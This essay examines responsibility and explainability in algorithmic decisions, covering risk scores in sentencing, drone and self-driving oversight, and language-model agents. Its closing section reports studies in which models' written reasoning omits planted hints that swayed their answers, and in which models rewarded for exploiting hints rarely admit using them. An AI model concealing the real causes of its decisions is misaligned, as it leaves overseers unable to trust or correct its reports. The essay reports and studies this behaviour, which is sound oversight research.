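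Requiring judges to give independent reasons is another way to keep them responsible for a sentence, because a judge who can justify it without the score does not need to understand the score. The trial judge said later that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, he was fully responsible for it, and the score was unnecessary. The rule works less well when the score decides a close case, because the judge can list independent reasons without ever examining the score.

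### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts should not use opaque models at all. Rudin distinguishes models too complicated for anyone to follow from those that are merely secret. COMPAS seems to be the second kind, since its documentation suggests that people could follow its formula if the company published it.

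Rudin also denies that courts would lose accuracy by switching to something simpler. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program found the list by searching for the one that minimises

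(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ sets how much the program penalizes complexity. When λ is 0.01, the program keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes, which Rudin reports are common in COMPAS forms. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5 per cent of forms with five entries.

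*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents a points scale that a judge could use. The scale predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. Suppose there are two defendants, Owen, who is 20 and has two prior arrests, and Martin, who is 35 and has six. Neither has been arrested for breaking a local ordinance, and we assume for now that both would be released immediately.

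| Item | Points | Owen | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance offences | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **2** |

Possible totals run from −1 to 4, and the corresponding risks are 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent. They follow the formula

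risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)),

so each point multiplies the odds of an arrest by e, or about 2.7. Owen and Martin both have a risk of 73.1 per cent.

The judge can see that different factors gave them the same total. If Owen were 30 and had the same record, he would score 1, and his risk would be 50 per cent. She can also see that, because the scale uses age at release, keeping Owen in prison until he is 25 would lower his predicted risk to 50 per cent even if prison did him no good. And she can see that the scale leaves out how serious the current crime is. Rudin writes that COMPAS leaves this out too, and suspects that many judges don't know it.

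Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if a transparent one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. The argument is most convincing where the data consist of a few meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests. It is harder to extend to X-rays, whose individual pixels mean nothing to a doctor, though Rudin thinks some kinds of transparent model are possible there too.

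### Copies of an opaque model

If a company refuses to publish its formula, an analyst can collect the outputs and train a simple model to reproduce them. This copy is a surrogate model, like the one LIME builds around a single case.

Rudin objects that a copy must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original perfectly there would be no need for the original. Even a copy that usually agrees with the original may make most of its errors about one group of people. Suppose a secret model uses age and criminal record, and the copy uses the record alone. They might agree on 90 per cent of defendants, and most of the rest might be young people with short records whom the secret model rates as dangerous. The copy would then fail for people like Owen, and a judge who consulted it would wrongly conclude that his age had played no part.

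A model built to copy another model's predictions may use different variables, even if its output always matches. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a copy could use race to reproduce many of the predictions of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica wrongly assumed that a copy used the same variables as the original in 2016, when its journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would prefer to call such copies "summaries of predictions".

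This criticism does not apply to another ProPublica finding, cited by the Wisconsin court, that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputes that finding, which came from comparing scores with what people later did. Anyone can make that comparison without the formula. A judge should distrust a surrogate model's explanation of why Owen scored high, but she can still use error rates to see whom the system tends to treat badly.

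### Whether readers catch a model's mistakes

Publishing a formula helps only if people use what they read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York flat prices with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that predicted the prices of flats. It used either two features of a flat or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the models gave identical predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice flats, participants judged twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last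 two flats were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

Participants who could see the formula of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it any more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants who could see a model's formula were also worse at correcting its mistakes on the two unusual flats than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the American median, gave similar results.

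The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who could read the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, telling some participants that certain flats had unusual features almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that the formula had drawn participants' attention away from the flats.

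These are old results about laypeople and property, and a judge who sentences people every week may do better. Later work still points to a limit on how much people can take in. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 participants to work out what supposedly readable models would predict, and how a prediction would change if an input changed. Participants were less accurate when the calculation had more steps. In the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations made participants more inclined to follow biased predictions.

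A defendant whose six arrests all come from one week of protests might be the equivalent of the flat with too many bathrooms. The scale would count his arrests the same way as Martin's six, so the judge would have to read the file to notice the difference. The experiments suggest that she should form her own view of the defendant before looking at his score, and that court staff should point out anything unusual about him. Both measures would also work with a secret formula.

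### Youth, risk and blame

Suppose the judge understands Owen's score completely and has checked his file for anything unusual. She knows that his youth has raised his predicted risk from 50 to 73 per cent. She still has to decide whether his youth is a reason to keep him in prison longer.

American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court has ruled out mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles, partly because it considers them less culpable than adults. Many states also allow for the immaturity of people in their early twenties. Yet young people are more likely to offend again. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) argues that a risk score can hide this conflict from the judge.

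Age alone explained 57 per cent of the variation in 4,020 COMPAS scores for violent reoffending, which officials in Broward County had used before trial. The current charge and criminal history together explained about 20 per cent, and sex and race about 10 per cent. Adding age to a statistical model that already contained all the other factors raised the share of variation it explained by 48 percentage points.

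This analysis is itself a surrogate, so Rudin's warning applies to it. Stevenson and Slobogin had no data on employment, for example, and COMPAS may penalise unemployment, which is more common among the young. They reply that young people get much higher scores either way. That is a good answer for a defendant who wants to know how the system treats people his age, but it doesn't show what the formula contains. COMPAS's maker has, however, acknowledged that age carries a lot of weight in this score.

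Stevenson and Slobogin worry that judges will take "high risk" as a statement about character. They describe an eighteen-year-old charged with possessing marijuana, who has another such charge pending and once failed to appear in court. He could easily get the same score as a forty-year-old charged with aggravated assault who has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The younger man's score mostly reflects his age, while the older man's reflects things he chose to do. Youth can raise a person's risk, but it can also lower his blame and is never a reason to blame him more. A judge who doesn't know how much the score depends on age may punish the eighteen-year-old for bad character he has never shown.

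Their remedy is to tell the judge which factors contributed most to each defendant's score. They don't think publishing the formula is enough. Virginia's risk forms are public, and on the form for fraud and larceny, being 18 rather than 50 adds 21 points, while having three or more adult felony convictions adds 15. Yet in a survey of Virginia's judges, only 29 per cent said they were very familiar with their risk tool, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

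A judge who uses a public form without reading it has a weaker excuse than the judge in *Loomis*, because she could have learned what it contains in a few minutes. She might reply, in the spirit of Neil Levy's argument, that nothing had prompted her to look. She has some support, since *Young and Dangerous*, a later article in the Michigan Law Review, found virtually no legal or empirical discussion of how these tools use youth, apart from Stevenson and Slobogin's. The excuse gets weaker as the problem becomes better known.

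Knowing how much weight the formula gives to age doesn't help her decide whether to count it. If punishment should match what people deserve, Owen's youth is no reason to lengthen his sentence and may be a reason to shorten it. If the aim is to lock people up while they are most likely to offend, his youth is a reason for a longer sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a legal system with both aims may use youth in both ways, provided that judges know they are doing so. The Wisconsin court was stricter, calling risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because they were not designed to serve all the purposes of sentencing.

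A court could instead choose a scale without age. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) includes two scales for predicting reoffending within two years. The Broward County scale adds a point for anyone aged 31 or younger, while the Kentucky scale adds points for two, three and five prior arrests and none for youth. Under the Kentucky scale, Martin would score higher than Owen. But leaving age out is also a moral choice, because it spares young defendants the extra point and bases the score entirely on arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

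Whether the judge is to blame if she chooses wrongly depends on whether moral ignorance is an excuse, which philosophers have long disputed. Suppose she adds two years to Owen's sentence because of his age, and this is unjust. If blame requires only that she knew the relevant facts, she is to blame, because the scale gave her those facts. If she also had to believe that she was doing wrong, a sincere belief that preventing crime justified the extra years might excuse her. This excuse is hard to accept from a judge, whose job includes thinking about what justifies punishment. An opaque score could have hidden the role of Owen's age, but the scale showed it, so she should have asked whether his age could justify a longer sentence.

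### Whose judgement a sentence expresses

In 2023, the philosopher Isaac Taylor argued that something could be lost even if a program chose sentences as well as any human. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs every case herself, while Judge Joe never uses his own judgement and always follows a program that is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence.

Taylor's argument starts from the idea that communities condemn crimes through sentencing. A longer sentence marks a crime as worse, and this public recognition of the wrong matters to victims. But condemnation has to come from someone, and Joe has not formed a view about any particular crime. He is responsible for relying on the program and can be asked to justify that, but it would make no sense to ask him why one burglar deserved three years and another deserved two. The sentences are therefore not his in the way condemnation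 requires. Taylor's argument concerns answerability and does not depend on whether anyone could blame Joe for an unjust sentence.

Taylor concludes that people acting for the political community must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions, that is, both the power and the willingness to make them. These people need not be judges, since officials who write a sentencing program could condemn crimes through its rules. Taylor sees two obstacles. No official writes the rules in a machine-learning system, and a private company has no standing to condemn anyone in the public's name unless public bodies effectively control it.

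A readable rule can let Joe make the value judgement himself. If he can see that a scale adds a point for being under 25, he can ask whether that should count against a defendant. If he thinks it should, and is prepared to defend this to Owen, then the judgement is his own, even though a program produced the rule. Judges often adopt other people's reasoning, and their decisions are still their own. Taylor allows for something like this, since a judge who understands the grounds of a recommendation and agrees with them keeps control of the sentence. But Taylor doubts that judges would really do this rather than simply trust the machine. The experiments with flats make that doubt reasonable, because people who could read the formula were no better at departing from it when they should have.

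Joe also has to check whether the rule makes sense for the person in front of him. If he only approves it in general, he has adopted a policy without judging the case. He may agree that arrests should count, for example, and still think it absurd to count them against a homeless man whose arrests were all for sleeping in a park.

A rule that predicts reoffending raises a further difficulty. A sentence that is longer because of what Owen might do next cannot express how bad his last crime was. Joe may sincerely believe that the state should detain people to prevent crime, and he can take responsibility for acting on that belief, but he would be protecting the public, not condemning Owen. Judy has the same problem if she lengthens a sentence because she thinks a defendant is dangerous. Taylor's argument may also exaggerate the loss, because the conviction and the punishment already express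 condemnation, whoever or whatever worked out the number of years.

### Risk scores in Catalonia

Courts in Catalonia still take risk scores into account, mostly after the sentence has begun. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes RisCanvi, which the region's prisons have used since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a rating of low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Twenty of them are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers in the prison use the rating in their evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole or changes to the conditions of a sentence. The EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk. An external audit in 2024 found that RisCanvi missed many people who went on to reoffend, and that its false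 alarm rate differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

Singh and Castillo compiled a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They trained readable alternatives to RisCanvi on part of it and tested them on the people released in 2019. They counted people as reoffending only if they entered prison under a new sentence, because arrest rates often differ between groups for reasons other than crime. Younger people were a higher risk by this measure too, with 50 per cent of those under 30 reoffending against 36 per cent of the rest. The new models were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, which supports Rudin's claim that courts don't have to give up accuracy for readability. Singh and Castillo also met a moral expectation by ensuring that a prisoner's progress towards rehabilitation can never raise his score.

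They then examined a kind of ignorance that remains after a judge has read a model from top to bottom. Many different models can be almost equally accurate. If L(h) is the error rate of a model h and L(h*) is that of the best one, the set of near-equals contains every h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Two members of the set can disagree about the same prisoner. A judge who reads that he is a high risk can trace every point in his score and still not know that an equally good model would have put him in the lower category. In the Catalan data, the models agreed far more often than they would in the worst case that theory allows, but some prisoners' results still depended on which model the developers happened to pick.

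Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the selected models assigns him. This gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt, while the public bears the risk that the rating is too low. Since a person counts as high-risk only if all the models agree, the policy must miss at least as many future offenders as any one of the models would alone. A court could not learn whether to accept that tradeoff by reading the models, however closely. If the Catalan authorities adopted the policy, they would have to defend it to prisoners and to the victims of people released under it.

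## Supervising a drone with seconds to decide

Someone who has to take over a failing delivery drone may have only seconds to decide, whereas a judge can put off a sentence until she has read the file, and a doctor can often order another test. With so little time, it is doubtful that the drone's supervisor meets the control condition. The knowledge condition is also in doubt, because explanations take time to read.

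Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for taking over when a system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They rank it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below spotting errors in a system that is still running. A drone supervisor with only seconds to decide may not manage even a handover.

### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, shown in 40-second videos. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

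A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four or two actions, or had only one available. On each of the first nine flights, one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants could be asked about a crash. They then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

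Participants with one option made better and faster choices than the others. Their better choices are unsurprising, since they could go wrong only by rejecting the option or running out of time. But they felt less responsible for the final crash, and less as though they had caused it or could have prevented it. They also gave lower ratings for knowledge, a measure of whether they could have foreseen the crash and whether they understood it. Participants with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed.

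Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also see a problem with this advice, because cutting six options to two did not significantly improve accuracy. The support helped only when it left the overseer no choice, which raises the question of why a human is needed.

The one-option group accepted less responsibility themselves, but they rated the developer about as responsible as the other groups did. In *Give Me a Choice*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) report that participants with one option also found the work less meaningful, and that this difference grew over the ten flights.

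### Choices that only look real

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the final flight, yet the groups with several options felt more responsible for it than the group with one. By Beckers's formula, a participant who picked the action she thought safest was not responsible for the crash, however many options she had, because no alternative looked better to her.

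Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that routinely ignores what the human does. An unattractive option that works is not a pseudo-option. For example, pressing a stop button for fun would be foolish, but it would still halt the production line.

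Participants with one option could always reject it, but they did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so they hardly had a choice. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible only when their choice is meaningful. In the final flight, however, several plausible but useless options were enough to make people feel responsible, which suggests a less comforting reading. A company could exploit this by leaving a useless second button on the screen. Its operators might then blame themselves for accidents they could not have prevented.

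Participants knew that a greyed-out button meant the AI system had classified an action as unsafe, but they were not told why. The experiment therefore did not test whether explanations would have made the one-option group feel more responsible, or helped the other groups choose better. The participants were also members of the public who did not risk losing a real drone, and the AI never removed the right answer during the first nine flights. Overseers whose system sometimes removes the right answer would have more reason to want an explanation, and more reason to reject the only option left.

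### When the explanation arrives

After each choice, participants saw on screen whether they had saved the drone or why it had crashed. This feedback could help them on a later flight, but it came too late for the one they had just supervised. Beckers's knowledge condition uses the probabilities the agent assigns before she acts. An operator who learns on Tuesday that a faulty altitude reading caused Monday's crash would then assign different probabilities, but she did not have them on Monday.

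A late explanation can still help an inquiry by revealing that the altitude reading was visibly wrong for half a minute and that a competent operator would have noticed. In that case she should have known, and she may be to blame for missing evidence that was in front of her at the time. The explanation only helps the inquiry discover a fault that already existed. If the evidence was not on her screen, she still has an excuse, however clear the cause looks afterwards.

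If the explanation appeared with the choice, the supervisor would have about three seconds to read it, because first decisions in the drone experiment took about four of the seven seconds available. Someone who reads four words a second could read twelve words in that time. That is enough for "landing here is unsafe because there is water below the drone", but not for five sentences of that length, one for each of five greyed-out buttons.

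The ten seconds between the alarm and the choice are more promising. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried giving explanations ahead of time to people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their program simulates the movements of the ship and nearby vessels in five-second steps. When it predicts that the system will change course or speed, it explains the manoeuvre beforehand.

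The system scores each possible route τ in a situation S by adding up costs,

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ),

where each f stands for one objective, such as avoiding a collision or staying on course. It proposes the route with the lowest total. The explanation compares this route with an alternative and reports the objective on which the proposed route has the biggest advantage. Suppose that a turn to starboard costs 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned course, while sailing straight on costs 9 and 0. The supervisor reads that the turn keeps the ships further apart.

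This keeps the message short, but by design it mentions only what favours the proposal, so the supervisor does not learn that the turn is worse at keeping the drone on course. Herbert's reason explanation was supposed to give him both sides, and a deadline makes that harder.

Four experienced ship's officers who tested the explanations found them useful, especially in encounters with several ships, but reported that the extra information added to their workload. In one of these encounters, three of the four rejected the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other ships and take a different route. They had enough time to disagree with the system, but they could pause and rewind the video, so the study does not show whether they would have had enough time at sea.

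### Learning the system's habits in advance

The company could train the operator in advance and give her a global explanation of how the system generally behaves. The seven-second limit would then matter less, because she would already have some of the knowledge she needs in an emergency.

Whether this works depends on what she has learned. Imagine that a drone's system has recommended landing 1,000 times. Nine of the 900 recommendations over dry ground were wrong, as were 40 of the 100 near water. An operator who knows only the overall error rate of 4.9 per cent has little reason to overrule any particular recommendation. If she knows that errors are more common near water, she can look for water on the video and choose another action if one is safer. But if the errors came from a loose sensor that affects nothing she can see, she might know all about loose sensors and still be unable to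 tell whether this drone has one. General knowledge is enough for a particular case when it includes a warning sign she can recognise in time and she knows what to do about it.

A 2018 accident meets this test surprisingly well. A test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A safety driver who knew this could have braked for anyone she saw crossing away from a crosswalk, without waiting for the car to do so. She would not have needed to know how the car was classifying this pedestrian.

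An explanation given when the alarm sounded would have come too late to be useful. Streetsblog (2019) reported that the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash. At 39 miles an hour, the speed at impact, a car travels about three and a half metres in that time.

Overseers also have to recall what they have learned while under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI for ambulance crews, cites research in which well-rehearsed checklist actions held up under high stress while communication and recall of the case got worse. A driver who has read about jaywalkers in a manual may therefore do worse than one who has practised braking for them. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes overseers to the system's errors before they have to catch them on the job. They also count a reflex as the person's own act. If someone hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory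 robot injures a worker, she has decided to stop it, even though she had no time to deliberate.

Training can therefore make an overseer responsible for decisions that she makes too fast to think about, but only for failures that the trainers knew of or could describe. If Uber never told its drivers about the limit, a driver was not to blame for not knowing about it. The company would have to explain why it had not found the limit or had not disclosed it.

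### The people who set the deadline

Design decisions partly determined what happened in the last second before the Tempe crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had built in to hold back planned braking for a full second. They wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. No pedestrian was in danger when they made that choice, and they could have taken weeks over it.

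Responsibility does not necessarily move back to the people who set a system's limits before it acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call setting such limits "anticipatory oversight", as opposed to watching the system in real time or reviewing its past decisions. An automated car's emergency brake works too fast for a driver to correct it, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves.

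Explanations that are useless to a safety driver at the wheel may still reach an engineer in time. She can examine why the software misclassified a pedestrian in a test, look for similar cases and change the setting before anyone gets hurt. Because she has more time than the driver, she has less excuse for not knowing.

The engineer who chose the one-second delay may still have an excuse. A car that brakes hard at every false alarm is also dangerous, so the delay might have been a defensible compromise given what the car's designers knew. She may not have been the one who knew that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Some deadlines are also not chosen by anyone, such as the time a drone with a broken propeller takes to hit the ground. But somebody decided to rely on a human to save the drone in those few seconds. An organisation can be asked to justify that decision, as it can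 when it sets the pace itself, for example in military targeting.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state a rule for dividing responsibility that applies here. A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

They count time as part of ability. A driver may have full authority over the steering wheel but little ability to use it if the car alerts her at the last moment. The rule limits what we may demand of her in response to the alarm, but it does not excuse what she did earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the safety driver in Tempe had been looking at her phone throughout the trip and looked up about one second before the impact. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate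 assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Using the phone was a benighting act in Holly Smith's sense, and the driver did not need an explanation of the software to know she should watch the road. Her fault does not reduce Uber's, since both can be to blame for the same death.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology. This is the reverse of a responsibility gap, but the two can occur together, because people who find nobody at fault may blame whoever was closest.

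Elish notes that within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary report described the software's failures. The Volvo's own safety features, which were switched off while Uber's software was driving, would probably have stopped the car in time. The example is imperfect because the driver's phone use meant she did deserve some blame, but treating her as the whole explanation was still a misattribution.

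Another of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots learn early to lower the nose in a stall. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm.

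The crew had more than four minutes, far longer than the drone supervisors had. Their general knowledge applied to the situation, but they lacked a display that helped them recognise it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening, although the investigators had also listed the plane's feedback and the crew's training among the causes.

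Sometimes the operator escapes blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators tend to become crumple zones in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when nobody yet knows what the machine did.

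An explanation that comes too late to help an overseer act can therefore still protect her. If a drone's operator can show that the system greyed out the one action that would have worked, she can answer anyone who blames her for choosing another. This is a good reason to record what a system did and why. The record protects her better if investigators get it before the public has decided who was at fault. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, expert reports described how a poorly designed control room had misled the operators, but the story that they had caused the accident persisted.

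### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of her situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three together make her morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one who also wants to do the job properly. It follows that if a well-meaning overseer could not have been effective, because the warning was too short or the buttons did nothing, she was not responsible either. Her employer therefore cannot present her as a safeguard and then blame her for the outcome.

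The condition about controlling one's own actions is easy to overlook. A supervisor may not meet it, because watching a fleet of vehicles that almost never fail may be so dull that a normal person cannot keep her mind on it. Explanations do not relieve this boredom, and a better system makes it worse by giving her even less to do.

*From 911 to Hospital* cites research finding that people follow an AI system's advice less blindly when they have enough time to consider it. A better display may save some of that time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one for people checking the work of AI agents. It set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Finding errors faster is valuable when a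 drone is falling, but confidence without accuracy is dangerous because an overseer who feels sure has less reason to take the controls.

Removing the deadline creates a different problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of past conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors could largely decide how and when to work, but they found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with one another gave them a sense of community, but they remained unsure whether they were having any effect.

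The doubt was reasonable, because the team used the corrections to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check their quality before they affected students. The tutors had the expertise and time to judge the assistant's answers, but for most of the term they had hardly more influence over what it told students than the drone supervisors with one button had over the final crash.

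## Language-model agents that explain themselves in words

Like the tutors, people who supervise AI agents spend much of their time reading logs. An agent carries out a task over many steps with little human help. Suppose a householder claims £9,000 from her insurer after a leaking pipe ruins her kitchen floor. The insurer's agent, which runs on a large language model, reads the policy, looks at the photographs, writes to the plumber, searches earlier claims and rejects the claim. It explains that the householder described a sudden leak, but the plumber found corrosion and the policy excludes gradual damage.

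This looks like the reason explanation that Herbert needed, because it gives considerations on both sides in words that a claims manager can check against the file. She can overturn the refusal and, for a single claim, has time to do so. But the file also contains a note in which a colleague who visited the house wrote "looks like wear and tear to me". Suppose the agent would have paid the claim without that note. The explanation doesn't mention that this offhand remark decided the claim, so the manager reads about corrosion, finds it in the plumber's report and lets the refusal stand.

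### Reasoning before the answer and accounts after it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A sentence about corrosion in that reasoning can therefore influence the decision that follows. An account that the model writes after deciding, such as the letter to the householder or a reply to the manager's questions the next day, cannot influence the decision. It may still be accurate, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that.

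Reasoning written before the answer isn't necessarily faithful either, because the model may have settled on a refusal before it started writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) sets four conditions for faithful reasoning. First, each step must matter to the answer. If the agent would still refuse after someone changed "corrosion" to "no corrosion" in its reasoning, that step did not affect the answer. Second, the answer must depend on the written reasoning, not on something else, such as the colleague's note. Third, the text must include every important cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound. The paper applies this last condition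 loosely, because a faithful report of bad reasoning will itself contain bad reasoning.

A correct answer does not show that a model met these conditions. In one of their examples, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in the next step without comment. The perimeter is correct, but the text does not include the calculation that produced the 13.

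### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether reasoning leaves out an important cause by planting one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. This happened 10,276 times. Another language model then read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. The measure is

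faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

The rate was 69.7 per cent overall, but it varied with the hint and with the model, from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
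| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are the most worrying for the insurer, because its agent reads colleagues' opinions in the files and, over a long task, keeps returning to its earlier conclusions.

Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a manager who sees only the agent's letter to the householder knows much less than one who can also read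 the reasoning.

Young's design follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who planted the same six kinds of hint. The sixth, a pattern in the position of the answers, rarely influenced Young's models. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. An insurer that rewards its agent for closing claims quickly could unintentionally produce a similar result.

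Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. The newer test used more explicit hints, its judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same texts a different way also raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model is, and a rate measured on exam questions may not hold for insurance claims. But every model tested left out some of the influences on its answers.

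As a rough calculation, suppose that a colleague's remark sways the agent in 20 of every 100 claims that contain one. Suppose also that the agent's reasoning mentions the remark in 54 per cent of those 20 cases, as with the professor's opinion, and never when the remark made no difference. The manager will then find a mention in about 11 claims and no mention in the other 89, about 9 of which the remark swayed. If she finds no mention, she can lower the probability that the remark swayed the decision from 20 per cent to about 10. If she sees only final answers, which mention such influences 29 per cent of the time, she can lower it only to about 15.

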